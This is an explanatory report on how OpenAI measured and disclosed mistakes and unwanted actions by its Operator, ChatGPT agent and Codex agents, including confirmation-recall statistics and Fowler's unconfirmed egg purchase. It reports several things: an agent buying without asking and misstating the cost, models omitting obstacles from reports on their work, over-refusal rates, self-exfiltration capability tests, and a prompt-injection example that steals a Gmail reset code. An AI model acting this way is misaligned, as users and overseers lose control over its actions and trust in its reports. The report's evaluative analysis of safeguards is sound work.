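# How OpenAI has reported errors and unwanted actions by Operator, ChatGPT agent and Codex

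## The three products and the documents that describe them

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as opening web pages, filling in forms, sending messages, running commands or editing files. It looks at the result of each step before choosing the next. This report covers three agents released by OpenAI: Operator, which worked in a web browser; ChatGPT agent, which added research tools and a command line; and Codex, which writes and runs software. An agent's mistake can go beyond a chatbot's bad answer, because the agent may already have bought something, sent an email or deleted a folder. OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents make such mistakes, but the figures count different things, and some of the terms used to describe them have special meanings.

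### Operator, ChatGPT agent and Codex

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview, at first only to Pro subscribers in the United States. The user typed a request and Operator worked on it in a remote browser by taking a screenshot, deciding where to click or what to type, acting, and taking another screenshot. Its model, the Computer-Using Agent, combined the image understanding of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewarded attempts). OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) explains that the model needed no special connection to each website because it used the same buttons and menus as a person. The examples in OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) are groceries, online forms and a campsite booking. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) notes that every demonstration showed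 a task that was already easy to do without an agent.

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent and announced that the separate Operator website would close. The new agent kept Operator's remote browser. The summary of OpenAI's system card lists three additions: multi-step research from an earlier tool, deep research; a terminal (a text window for running commands) with limited network access; and links to outside accounts such as Google Drive. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, part of a catalogue hosted at MIT, notes that the agent ran on its own virtual computer. It therefore could not directly access files on a user's laptop, but once the user had signed it in to an account, it could share files or change settings there.

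ChatGPT agent lasted about a year. In June 2026 OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, still explained how to use it, but by September the page opened with a notice that the agent "is no longer available". The notice directs users to ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer jobs that runs on Codex technology. OpenAI launched Work on 9 July 2026 with the post *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). In November OpenAI was planning to merge Work with ordinary chat (Mangalam, *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience*, 2026).

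Codex is the only one of the three that OpenAI still offers under its own name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the two places it runs. In the cloud, Codex works in an isolated container, in effect a separate computer that OpenAI hosts, with network access off by default. On the user's own machine, it runs commands inside a sandbox that by default blocks network access and limits edits to the current project. The user can approve running a command outside the sandbox with full access, in which case a bad command can affect files anywhere on the disk.

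In July 2026 OpenAI said Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, over a million of whom used it for work outside software development. That month OpenAI merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app, where Codex stays a separate experience even under the November plan, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT could soon do much more than answer questions*. *Codex Cloud usa browser e desktop*, a report on the Italian site Punto Informatico, describes how by early December the cloud version could also operate a browser and a desktop. Codex now clicks through screens much as Operator did, so it can presumably make the same kind of misclicks.

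The models change faster than the products. OpenAI's system card of February 2026 covers GPT-5.3-Codex. In May, the sample settings on OpenAI's developer page *Codex Models* used GPT-5.5. Since 17 November 2026, Codex users have had the two models presented in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, with Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. An error rate applies only to one model at one date, so no figure from 2025 describes what Codex users have today.

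### System cards, launch posts and help pages

A system card is a document that OpenAI publishes with a model or product to describe its risks, the tests OpenAI ran and the safeguards it built. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) is typical of the early ones. It covers red teaming (having people attack a system to find its weak points), an assessment under the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI's scheme for grading dangerous capabilities) and the measures OpenAI took to address the problems it found. An addendum extends an earlier card, so a reader needs both. Sometimes OpenAI adds to the card itself, as it did in March 2025 with a section on opening Operator's model to selected developers.

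OpenAI writes these documents about its own products. In the Operator card's acknowledgements, it thanks its Safety Systems, Legal, Security, Communications and Product Marketing teams. External red teamers in twenty countries, who together spoke two dozen languages, tested Operator, and OpenAI notes that taking part does not mean they endorse its plans or policies. OpenAI advised them against tasks that could do real harm, so some built mock websites, databases or emails instead. The company acknowledges that their findings may therefore miss the worst cases.

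Operator's card describes a product and covers three specific risks: harmful tasks, model mistakes and prompt injections. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes two models that run in several products. It includes a change log and sections on OpenAI's internal use of the models, AI self-improvement and "Blocker Deception". The last apparently refers to a behaviour reported in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), which says that both models more often leave out the obstacles they met when they report on their work. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that a lot of what is in a system card has to be there in case something goes wrong, and looks exactly as one would expect. Someone looking for wrong purchases or lost files has to find a few paragraphs among the other material.

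OpenAI publishes launch posts alongside its products to interest customers. In the Operator post, it admits that the agent may make mistakes and has trouble with slideshows and calendars, but says it can correct itself or hand control back to the user. The post includes a compliment from an Instacart executive but leaves out the error count given in the system card, which was thirteen errors in a hundred test tasks.

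OpenAI writes its help pages for people who already have the product, and it overwrites them. In September 2026, the ChatGPT agent page still listed the old monthly limits of 40 messages for Plus subscribers and 400 for Pro below its closing notice. OpenAI advises users there to avoid open-ended prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything", and to stop the task if something looks suspicious. The page doesn't give rates of errors or unwanted actions either.

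That leaves the cards as the main public source of numbers. They mostly describe the company's own tests before release, so they are a poor guide to what has happened to customers. Outside records are also thin. The AI Agent Index lists "None found" under known incidents for ChatGPT agent, which could mean that little went wrong or that nobody collected the cases.

### Four kinds of unwanted outcome

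If someone asks an agent to buy a pair of shoes and it buys the wrong pair, it has made a slip, meaning it pursued the right goal but got a step wrong. Slips can be simple copying errors. OpenAI found that when Operator had to copy a long random string, such as a Bitcoin wallet address, it almost always read the characters off the screenshot instead of using copy and paste, and so got some of them wrong.

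If someone asks Codex to fix one bug, it might also undo changes they had made to the same project by hand. Codex may well have fixed the bug, but undoing those changes is an action beyond the request.

The harm can also start with the user. The Operator card gives the example of a user who wants a regulated chemical delivered to a home address. An agent that obeyed would be doing what its user intended, so preventing the harm requires the agent to refuse.

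An unwanted action can also start with a third party. On its help page, OpenAI gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner, using their calendar and recent emails. The agent comes across a web page where a stranger has planted a comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to a malicious site. This is prompt injection, in which the agent treats text it was only supposed to read as a command.

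This report covers both mistakes and actions beyond the user's request, which OpenAI put into one class in 2025. Its Operator card sorts risks by which party "might be misaligned": the user, who asks for something harmful; the website, which is adversarial; or the model, which "makes a harmful mistake". Mistakes and unrequested actions can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI lists "clean the folder" among the requests that can go badly wrong in Codex, because an agent may carry it out with a command that permanently deletes files. If the user loses unsaved work that way, the agent may have misread "clean" or may have done more than anyone allowed, and an evaluator has to guess what the user meant to decide which. Prompt injection also fits more than one category. The Operator card treats it as a class of its own and then, a few paragraphs later, as "the final category for model mistakes". This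 is partly reasonable, since an agent that obeys a planted command has also failed its user. Some safeguards also work against both problems. For example, a question such as "Shall I send this?" gives the user a chance to catch a wrong address, whether the model or an attacker put it there.

### Two senses of "aligned"

OpenAI wanted Operator's model to be "aligned to the user's intent as closely and often as possible", and it counted any action that departed from that intent and did some harm as a model mistake. A mild example is a typo in a sent email. Alignment in this sense applies to a single action on a single task, and one can check it by comparing the result with the request.

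The other sense concerns whether the model tends to act against what people want across many tasks. OpenAI uses it in the same card, writing that an agent with a greater ability to copy itself out of its developer's control, improve itself or acquire resources would pose "challenges to alignment and oversight". OpenAI then tested Operator's ability to do these things. Operator failed at most of the relevant tasks, partly because it handled code so badly through screenshots, and OpenAI rated the risk Low. Because the tests measured ability, they cannot show whether a more capable model would be inclined to do such things.

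An agent that misreads a screen and buys the wrong shoes is misaligned only in the sense that it failed at that task. Its owner has far more reason to worry if it buys the right shoes but uses a colleague's discount code and leaves that out of its report, even though the user got what they wanted. Asking for confirmation guards against slips because the agent shows the user what it is about to do, but it works less well if the agent's account of its own actions is unreliable. One bad result seldom reveals a tendency, so an evaluator needs many runs or a look at the model's reasoning, which is roughly what OpenAI did when it rated the severity of its own coding agents' unrequested actions.

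By 2026 OpenAI's wording does not separate the two. In a post on GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September that year, OpenAI calls it "our most aligned model yet, with stronger adherence to human intent and authorization". It supports this with a test of unintended outcomes, such as sharing a dashboard too broadly or deleting data. "Authorization" is a useful addition because it covers what the user permitted as well as what the user meant, but a count of unintended outcomes still combines mistakes with deliberate actions.

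### Recall, and what a rate is a rate of

Recall is the share of cases needing a response that got one. If an agent should pause to ask the user for confirmation before twenty purchases in a test, and it asks before eighteen, its confirmation recall is 90%. Needless questions don't lower recall, so an agent that asks before every click scores 100%, though it would annoy its user. Needless questions do lower precision, which is the share of alarms or questions that were warranted.

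The monitor that OpenAI ran alongside Operator to catch prompt injections is a good case to practise on, because OpenAI gives the numbers underneath the percentages. On 77 injection attempts it missed one, for a recall of 99%, and its precision was 90%. On normal use it flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 1 in 300. That is a small rate per screen. But if a shopping task takes fifty screens (an invented figure) and false alarms fall independently, the chance of at least one in the task is

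1 − (1 − 46/13,704)^50 ≈ 0.15

so roughly one task in seven stops for no reason. The precision is just as sensitive to its surroundings. It comes from a test set with plenty of attacks in it. If only one screen in 10,000 carried an attack, the same monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for each true one, and its precision would fall to about 3%.

Agent error rates behave the same way, and they are given per task, per risky action, or per turn (one round of the agent's work in a conversation). An agent with a confirmation recall of 90% per risky action would ask every time in only 0.9³, or 73%, of tasks with three such actions. A rate of one bad action in 1,000 turns gives an 18% chance of at least one in a 200-turn session, though it looks far better than a rate of one in 100 tasks. If one Codex user in 10,000 lost files in a given week, that would be 500 people, based on OpenAI's figure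 of 5 million users.

Comparisons between models often give the relative change without the underlying rates. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports how much less often it produced unintended outcomes than an older model did. A fall of half could be from 40 in 100 to 20, or from 4 in 10,000 to 2. Results also depend on the tasks tested. OpenAI drew Astra's from "the hardest business scenarios", whereas for Operator it wrote prompts that resembled what it expected users to ask. Harder tasks should produce more failures, so an agent that scores worse on a hard test may still be better than one that scores well on ordinary requests.

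## Operator in 2025: thirteen errors in a hundred tasks

### The hundred prompts

Before releasing Operator in January 2025, OpenAI ran its model on 100 prompts of the kind it expected users to type, such as purchases and email chores. It ran the "unmitigated" model, meaning the model without the safeguards that the released product had around it. OpenAI counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. OpenAI describes the other five as "to some degree, irreversible or possibly severe":

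- Operator sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- In two cases it wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk.
- It put the wrong date on a reminder for the user to take their medication.
- It ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

Three of the five errors happened in email. Email labels work roughly like folders, so removing them in bulk leaves the messages intact but destroys the user's filing. The severity of the medication error depends on the medicine and how much the user relies on the reminder. None of the five comes near the top of OpenAI's severity scale, which gives the example of transferring a large sum to the wrong party.

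The count leaves out harmless failures, which were common for Operator's model. On launch day OpenAI reported that the model completed 58.1% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark built on offline copies of shops, forums and similar sites, and 38.1% of those in OSWorld, which tests the use of a whole operating system. Humans complete 78.2% and 72.4%, respectively. In OpenAI's own trials the model found a suitable Seattle townhouse on a property site in 3 of 10 attempts. A failed house search wastes time but changes nothing, so it presumably wouldn't count as a model mistake. The model also failed 13% of tasks on a third benchmark, WebVoyager, but the match with the 13 errors is a coincidence.

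Keegan, in *OpenAI's "Operator" is here to slowly take over your computer*, overstated the severity of the errors when he wrote that Operator made "a consequential mistake 13% of the time in early testing". He later added that some of the mistakes were easily reversible nuisances, but OpenAI considered only five of the errors possibly severe, which is 5% of the tasks. Both percentages also describe the model on its own, which no customer could use.

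A hundred prompts is a small sample, and another hundred of the same kind would have produced a different count. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a range around a share observed in a small sample, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.13 and n = 100, it runs from 7.8% to 21.0%. For the five serious errors it runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. So the test is compatible with a serious error in one task out of 45, or in one out of nine. It also couldn't have detected a moderate improvement. If a better model had made seven errors on a fresh hundred prompts, chance alone could easily explain the difference.

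These intervals assume that the prompts were independent and that no prompt produced two errors. They cover only chance variation in sampling, and the choice of prompts is probably a larger source of uncertainty. OpenAI wrote the prompts before Operator had any customers, and it published neither the prompts nor the rules for judging what counted as a nuisance. It also warns that Operator may "exhibit different patterns of errors or model mistakes" when people use it in unforeseen ways.

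### Which actions need a question

OpenAI based its safeguards on a policy for risky tasks and actions. A task is what the user wants done, such as buying shoes, and an action is a step the model takes towards it, such as searching a shop, going to the checkout or paying. OpenAI graded both by how much harm they could do to the user or anyone else, and by how easily someone could undo them. Paying for shoes needs a safeguard, but searching for them does not. OpenAI judged a few tasks, such as buying or selling stocks, too risky under any amount of supervision, so Operator was not supposed to do them at all.

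For most risky actions, the safeguard is that Operator should ask the user to confirm before it finalises anything that, in the card's words, "affects the state of the world", such as a purchase or an email. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* reproduces a leaked copy of Operator's system prompt (the standing text that a developer places ahead of the user's request), obtained by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Under these instructions, the model should ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, including purchases, deletions, edits to data, appointments and messages. It should not ask before intermediate steps, such as adding items to a cart. An agent following this rule can therefore fill a cart with the wrong items without asking the user to confirm anything until checkout.

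OpenAI tested whether the model asked for confirmation on 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action. With the safeguards in place, its average confirmation recall was 92%. If every task had equal weight, it failed to ask for confirmation in about 49 of them. With a sample this large, the 95% confidence interval is about 90% to 94%.

But the average may hide large differences between categories. Each category has about 30 tasks, and OpenAI gives no breakdown. Nineteen categories at 94.5% and one at 45% would average 92%, and a user would want to know if the 45% was for deleting files or for sending money. OpenAI doesn't report precision either, so nobody outside the company can tell how many needless questions Operator asked to reach 92%.

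OpenAI also trained Operator to refuse some legitimate requests, such as banking transactions and high-stakes decisions like whom to hire, because a mistake would be too harmful. Operator refused 94% of such requests in an artificially generated test set, but OpenAI doesn't give the size of the set. In a separate test, it refused 97% of harmful requests, such as orders for illicit goods. OpenAI acknowledges that Operator refuses too much in general. On ChatGPT's standard test, the model avoided needless refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o.

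Watch mode covers sites where a mistake could do more damage, especially email. On these sites, Operator pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page, then shows a warning with two buttons, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task". OpenAI gives no figure for how many errors watch mode prevents. Such a figure would be hard to produce without studying users, because the software can detect that the page is open and the user has been active, but not whether they are reading. Operator was also slow to watch. In OpenAI's demonstrations, Keegan counted 152 steps for a grammar quiz and 146 for working out the refund on a cancelled order.

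Watch mode has one advantage over refusals and confirmations: it runs outside the model, while they depend on the model recognising that a request or an action is risky. OpenAI calls the three safeguards a layered approach, in which each layer reduces the risk further. If 6% of banking requests got past the refusal and 8% of payments went ahead without confirmation, and the two failures were independent, only about 0.5% would escape both. But the failures may not be independent, because a model that doesn't recognise a page as a bank's could easily fail at both.

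### Where the 90% comes from

After listing the errors, OpenAI states that confirmations "reduced the risk by approximately 90%". The card contains no working for this number. The simplest reconstruction takes the errors of the unprotected model and keeps only those that happen when the model doesn't ask:

13 × (1 − 0.92) ≈ 1.0 error per 100 tasks

5 × (1 − 0.92) = 0.4 serious errors per 100 tasks

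That is a 92% reduction, which OpenAI could well have rounded to "approximately 90%". If so, the 90% is the confirmation recall restated, assuming that users always catch the error when asked. OpenAI may instead have rerun the 100 prompts with confirmations switched on and found about one remaining error. The 90% would then be a measurement, although one error in 100 has a confidence interval of 0.2% to 5.4%, and someone still had to play the user who answered the questions.

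To see how much depends on the user, let r be the confirmation recall and d the share of errors that users notice and stop when asked. Of E errors, the number left is E × (1 − r × d). With r at 92%:

| Errors users catch when asked | Errors left per 100 tasks | Serious errors left per 100 tasks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 92% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.9 | 83% |
| 75% | 4.0 | 1.6 | 69% |
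| 50% | 7.0 | 2.7 | 46% |

To reach a reduction of 90%, users would have to catch 98% of the errors put in front of them.

That seems too optimistic. No study in hand measured d for Operator's confirmations, but *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested people working with an agent that, like Operator, operates a computer. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical trouble, person and agent together got the result wrong in one of nine attempts at one task, five of ten at another and ten of twelve at a third. The paper describes what the participants missed as "small but impactful errors", a description that also fits a wrong date on a medication reminder. The participants were reviewing work as a whole, which is harder than answering a single question about a single purchase, and the researchers chose the tasks. The results therefore can't supply a value for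 d, but they make 98% look unlikely.

People may also not realise that they have stopped checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) first studied the everyday AI use of 12 people, who could describe having overseen an agent less closely but often didn't recognise it while it was happening. A controlled study followed, in which 36 people used a coding agent whose output sometimes had silent defects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a controlled study of the same size, perhaps the same one, in which people were confident while they missed silent defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the fault. Checking code differs from checking a shopping cart, but a wrong recipient in an otherwise good email is also a silent defect.

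The wording of the confirmation question matters too. In one of OpenAI's two examples of a good confirmation, a user wants to delete all the emails under a label for GitHub notifications. Operator replies that it has selected all of them and asks whether to proceed. According to OpenAI's description of the accompanying screenshot, the inbox shows GitHub notifications and an email about a team meeting, and two emails are selected. A user who reads only the question can't tell whether the meeting email is one of the two. They would have to check the screen, which is work an agent is largely meant to save them.

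The calculation also assumes that the model is as likely to ask when it has made a mistake as when it has not. If it asks in 92% of all cases but in only 70% of those where it has misunderstood the request, even perfectly attentive users would miss 3.9 errors per 100 tasks, because the model would not ask about 30% of the 13. This is plausible for some kinds of error, such as when the model wrongly treats a purchase as already approved and that same mistake keeps it from asking.

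Better questions can help only so much, since people tire of answering them. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often an agent should stop for confirmation, counting only the user's time as a loss. The paper acknowledges that errors can do far more harm than wasting time, as when an agent emails the wrong person or permanently deletes a file. It suggests that future work explore compulsory checks on high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. As agents improve, the purpose of checking is expected to shift from catching frequent errors to keeping users from becoming complacent. In the formula, d may fall along with E, so a more accurate agent could get less protection from the same confirmations.

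### A dozen eggs for $31.43

Within weeks of the launch, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that Operator had made a purchase without his confirmation. In *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), he describes asking it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and logged it in to grocery delivery services, and realised later that this also gave it access to the credit cards saved there.

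Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart instead, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 without asking for permission, and a tip, a priority fee, delivery, service and a bag brought the total to $31.43. Afterwards it reported the purchase but gave the total as $19.68. Fowler thinks this was probably because Instacart's checkout screen hid some of the fees.

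OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. In a statement, the company said it was examining "why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It said it had already begun introducing stricter confirmation requirements for transactions and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask by default.

Fowler writes that the agent "went rogue" and "actively broke out of safety guardrails". What he could reconstruct afterwards shows that Operator bought the eggs without asking, but not why. The prompt leaves some room for misunderstanding, since it mentions delivery and came with an address. The AI Incident Database files the case, *Incident 1028*, under "lack of capability or robustness" and marks it as unintentional. That adds little, because a machine classified the case and the entry relies on Fowler's article alone.

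The purchase is consistent with the published figures. If Operator fails to ask before 8% of risky actions, it makes roughly one purchase in twelve without asking, so it isn't surprising that a journalist encountered one. A single case can't show that the true rate was higher than 8%. The purchase was also an ordinary use of the product, since OpenAI had named Instacart among the companies it was working with at launch.

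The case is more informative about the 90% claim because it combines failures that the calculation treats as unrelated. Operator went beyond the request and also skipped the confirmation. If it had asked, it might have quoted $19.68, and Fowler would have been deciding on a price about $12 too low. He found the same weakness in another test that week, when Operator missed a minus sign and told him he could switch to an internet plan costing $13 a month. The page actually offered a plan $13 cheaper than his current one. A confirmation protects the user only if the agent has read the screen correctly or the user checks it too.

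The other safeguards in the launch post would not have helped. Operator was supposed to hand over control when a site required payment details, but Fowler's card was already on file. Watch mode would have paused the session when he walked away, but it evidently didn't apply to Instacart.

### "The model might be misaligned"

OpenAI called the egg purchase a mistake, and in the Operator card it also counts harmful mistakes as misalignment. It grouped the risks in the card by "misaligned actors" and says only that it found this "fruitful".

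"Misaligned" means something different for the user, the website and the model. A user who orders a regulated chemical is misaligned with the law and OpenAI's usage policies, even though the order is what they want. A website is misaligned when it works against the user. The model is misaligned when it departs from the user's intent in a way that causes harm. An agent that emails the wrong person is therefore misaligned, but one that crashes after drafting the email is not, because nothing was sent.

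The definition also covers only mistakes, not cases where a model knows what the user wants and does something else. In a research post published the same day as the card, OpenAI did not use the term "misaligned actors". It sorted the risks into misuse, model mistakes and frontier risks, and defined a model mistake more clearly, as a case where the model "accidentally takes an action that the user didn't intend".

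A systems programmer and security researcher posting as Dentosal objected to the wording on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Dentosal could accept calling a user or a website misaligned, but asked why the word should apply to a model that makes a mistake: "To me, misalignment would mean doing that on purpose." Dentosal also wondered if this was another attempt to erode the meaning of "alignment".

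Another reader doubted that. They guessed that OpenAI's staff had grouped intentional bad actions with mistakes because this is a reasonable starting point for building safeguards, and had then failed to explain it. They weren't sure they agreed with the approach, but it didn't seem crazy to them. Dentosal granted that it might be unintentional, but found mistakes "quite suspicious when they're also useful for your agenda". Dentosal added that the card never mentions the possibility of a model acting maliciously, so perhaps that was out of scope.

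Dentosal doesn't say what the agenda is. One possibility is that if typos count as misalignment, a company can report fewer typos as progress on alignment, and readers who understand the word in its stronger sense will be reassured about something nobody tested. Nothing in the card shows that OpenAI intended this, but the card's use of the word is still ambiguous.

Some of Operator's safeguards protect against both mistakes and deliberate misbehaviour. Watch mode does this because it pauses the session regardless of what the model is doing or why. Confirmations depend on the model, which decides when to ask and writes the question, so they work against mistakes as long as the model is trying to ask when it should. The 92% recall measures how often Operator asked when it should have on test tasks, and it would not predict the behaviour of an agent that had some reason to avoid asking. In January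 2025 this was a remote worry, because Operator coped badly with anything complicated. It matters more for the stronger agents that OpenAI released later.

### The o3 version in May

On 23 May 2025 OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based model in Operator with one based on o3, a newer model trained to reason at length before answering. Developers using the model through OpenAI's API stayed on the old one. OpenAI (2025) described the change in a five-page addendum to the o3 system card. The company had trained the new model on additional safety data, some of it meant to teach the model when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse.

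OpenAI reran the confirmation test from January, and the score rose from 92% to 94%. On 607 tasks that is about 12 more confirmations, a gain small enough to be partly luck. Operator also asked before 100% of the financial transactions in the set. It had failed to ask before this kind of action in Fowler's test, and OpenAI had promised stricter confirmations for it, though the addendum doesn't mention the eggs. OpenAI gives no earlier score for financial transactions, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It also doesn't say how many there were. If there were about 30, the average for a category, a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

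The remaining checks were limited. OpenAI's staff manually went through nine scenarios in which Operator might leak private data and concluded that "a low level of residual risk" remained. In the prompt injection test, the model fell for planted instructions in 20% of cases, down from 23%. The January set contained 31 scenarios, so if OpenAI kept it unchanged, the improvement is about one scenario. Needless refusals fell more clearly, from 30% to 13%. The model had previously declined 94% of banking and other high-stakes tasks, and OpenAI gives no new figure.

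It also didn't repeat the test of 100 everyday prompts, and it refers readers to the January card for details of the safeguards against model mistakes. The new model was more capable, so it may well have made fewer than 13 errors, but OpenAI published no count. After the upgrade, a writer at the newsletter Understanding AI spent a week with three computer-use agents, including Operator. The writer found that they were slow and clunky, made a lot of mistakes, and were not close to ready for real use. This is one person's experience and doesn't include an error count, so it can't replace the missing number.

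The addendum also defines model mistakes slightly differently. In January, the model "mistakenly takes some action misaligned with the user's intent", and the action "causes some harm". The May definition omits "mistakenly" and makes the harm only potential: "when the model takes actions misaligned with the user's intent, potentially causing harm". The section is still titled "Model mistakes", and the most likely explanation is that someone shortened the sentence. Read literally, though, the May definition covers an agent that goes against the user on purpose, which the January definition excluded.

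OpenAI continued to score confirmations for Operator's successor in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025). The GPT-4o-based model, which Operator's users had for four months, made the 13 errors in 100 tasks.

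## ChatGPT agent in July 2025: how often it asked before acting

OpenAI published the ChatGPT agent system card on 17 July 2025, the day it released the product. Its short section on errors gives two examples of what could go wrong, two safeguards and a table of three tests. The tests cover whether the agent asks the user before acting and whether it protects private data, but not how often it buys the wrong thing.

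### "Agent makes a mistake"

OpenAI warned that ChatGPT agent "may inadvertently buy the wrong product", or may type personal information into an online form when the user didn't expect to share it. Private data had become a bigger worry because the agent could read a user's email and Google Drive. The agent could leak this data even without an attacker. For example, while booking a table, it might fill in a field for a home address because it has seen the address in an email.

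For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI keeps the three kinds of risk from the Operator card but drops the label "misaligned actors", so a wrong purchase now counts as a mistake. Its summary of the risks also lists under mistakes an agent that "fails to get user confirmation when it should". By that wording, an agent that buys the right shoes without asking has made a mistake, whereas the Operator card counted only errors that did some harm.

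ChatGPT agent uses Operator's confirmations and watch mode as safeguards. Its watch mode switches on when the agent enters a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stays on for the rest of the task.

Watch mode covered only the visual browser, in which the agent clicked through pages as Operator did. The agent also had a text browser, a terminal and connectors, which linked it to accounts such as Gmail. The terminal could download only images and certain datasets. Connectors let the agent read an inbox or a calendar, but according to OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the user had to log in through the browser before the agent could change anything there. At launch, then, most of the damage the agent could do was through the visual browser, where both safeguards applied.

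### What the 91.0% measures

The main test is again confirmation recall, on which the agent scored 91.0%. OpenAI also reports separate scores for three kinds of critical action. The agent asked before 100.0% of permission changes (on a shared document, for example), 99.9% of high-stakes messages and 100.0% of payments.

The misses must therefore be mostly among less critical actions. If OpenAI still averaged over the 20 categories of its January test, and the three critical kinds were among them, the other 17 averaged 89.4%. Errors in less critical actions can still be serious. Three of the five serious errors that Operator made in January were two bulk removals of email labels and a wrong date on a medication reminder. These involved no payment or permissions, and presumably wouldn't count as high-stakes messages either.

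The 99.9% score also implies that the test had at least 667 cases, because one miss among fewer cases would round to 99.8% or lower. The whole January test had only 607 tasks, so OpenAI either wrote many more cases or ran the same ones repeatedly. Repeated runs would make the score less informative, because an agent that always asks in one scenario may still fail to ask in another.

OpenAI attaches a caveat to the 91.0%: it "is an underestimate of the true confirmation rate", because a large fraction of the failures are false negatives. A false negative here is presumably a case in which the agent did ask, or had no need to, and the test still recorded a miss. If f is the share of recorded misses that are false, the corrected score is

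91% + 9% × f

With half of the misses false, the true rate would be 95.5%, and with 80% false it would be 98.2%. OpenAI doesn't give f.

The caveat is plausible, since deciding whether an action needed a question is often a matter of judgment. But OpenAI describes errors only among the failures and doesn't say whether it also checked the passes. Rechecking only the failures can't lower the score. Some passes may have been wrong because the agent asked too late, or too vaguely for the user to spot the problem. If half of the failures and 5% of the passes were marked wrongly, the corrections would roughly cancel out and the true rate would still be about 91%.

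Readers can check little beyond this arithmetic because OpenAI doesn't publish the test cases, their number, the grading rules or any transcripts. As with Operator, it also doesn't report precision.

### Operator's scores, restated

In the same table, OpenAI gives Operator's confirmation recall as 90.8% for the GPT-4o version and 92.1% for the o3 version. Its earlier documents gave 92% and 94%, and rounding doesn't explain the differences.

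OpenAI doesn't comment on the change. It may have altered the cases or the grading, or tested newer versions of the models. Its 2026 system cards note that scores for older models come from their latest versions and can differ slightly from those published at launch. The 91.0% score is weak evidence that the test itself changed, because no whole number of passes out of January's 607 tasks gives that figure (552 passes make 90.9% and 553 make 91.1%). An average that weighted the categories could still come to 91.0%.

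In the July table, the agent's confirmation rate of 91.0% is 0.2 points above the first Operator's and 1.1 points below the second's. On a test of about 600 cases, two models with the same true rate would usually score within about 3 points of each other, so the table gives no good reason to rank the three. Comparing the agent's 91.0% with the rates in the older cards would make it look as if confirmations had got worse.

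### No count of errors per task

OpenAI had counted 13 errors in 100 everyday prompts for Operator. The table on mistakes has no such count for ChatGPT agent, which had a new model and more tools. OpenAI accurately titles the table as a set of evaluations for "risk mitigations". It shows how well the safeguards worked when the agent was about to act, but not how often the agent was about to do the wrong thing. OpenAI also does not repeat its estimate that confirmations cut the risk by about 90%, which it could not have applied without an error count.

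The additional tools could increase or reduce the number of errors. Text is easier for a model to read than a screenshot, so an agent that can look up a calendar through a connector should misread fewer dates. But the agent also took on longer jobs, which gave it more chances to make an error before checkout. One of OpenAI's launch examples is to "plan and buy ingredients to make Japanese breakfast for four". If the agent mistakenly plans for two, the shopping cart will match its plan, and the confirmation question at the end may not reveal the error.

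The card does give an error rate for research. On SimpleQA, a set of four thousand short factual questions, the agent answered 7.9% wrong, compared with 4.6% for o3 with browsing. After a manual check, OpenAI partly blamed its grading rubric, because the agent's more thorough research had found possible errors in the reference answers. SimpleQA involves no purchases or emails, so its error rate can't replace a count like Operator's.

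OpenAI staff manually tested the agent on eight tasks with a high risk of mistakenly sharing private data, and it passed all eight. By the same Wilson interval used for Operator's errors, the true failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as about 32%. The tasks were meant to be hard, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, but the test can't show how much lower.

The agent did much worse when a planted instruction told it to fetch sensitive information and send it out. It resisted in 67% of these tests, compared with 75% for the o3 version of Operator. OpenAI notes that these figures are for the model alone, without the monitors and filters around it. They still suggest that the eight passes are weak evidence of how the agent treats private data on a hostile page.

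OpenAI has since tested some wrong outcomes directly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls actions such as unauthorised transactions "misaligned", whereas in July 2025 OpenAI would have called a wrong purchase a mistake.

### Bank transfers

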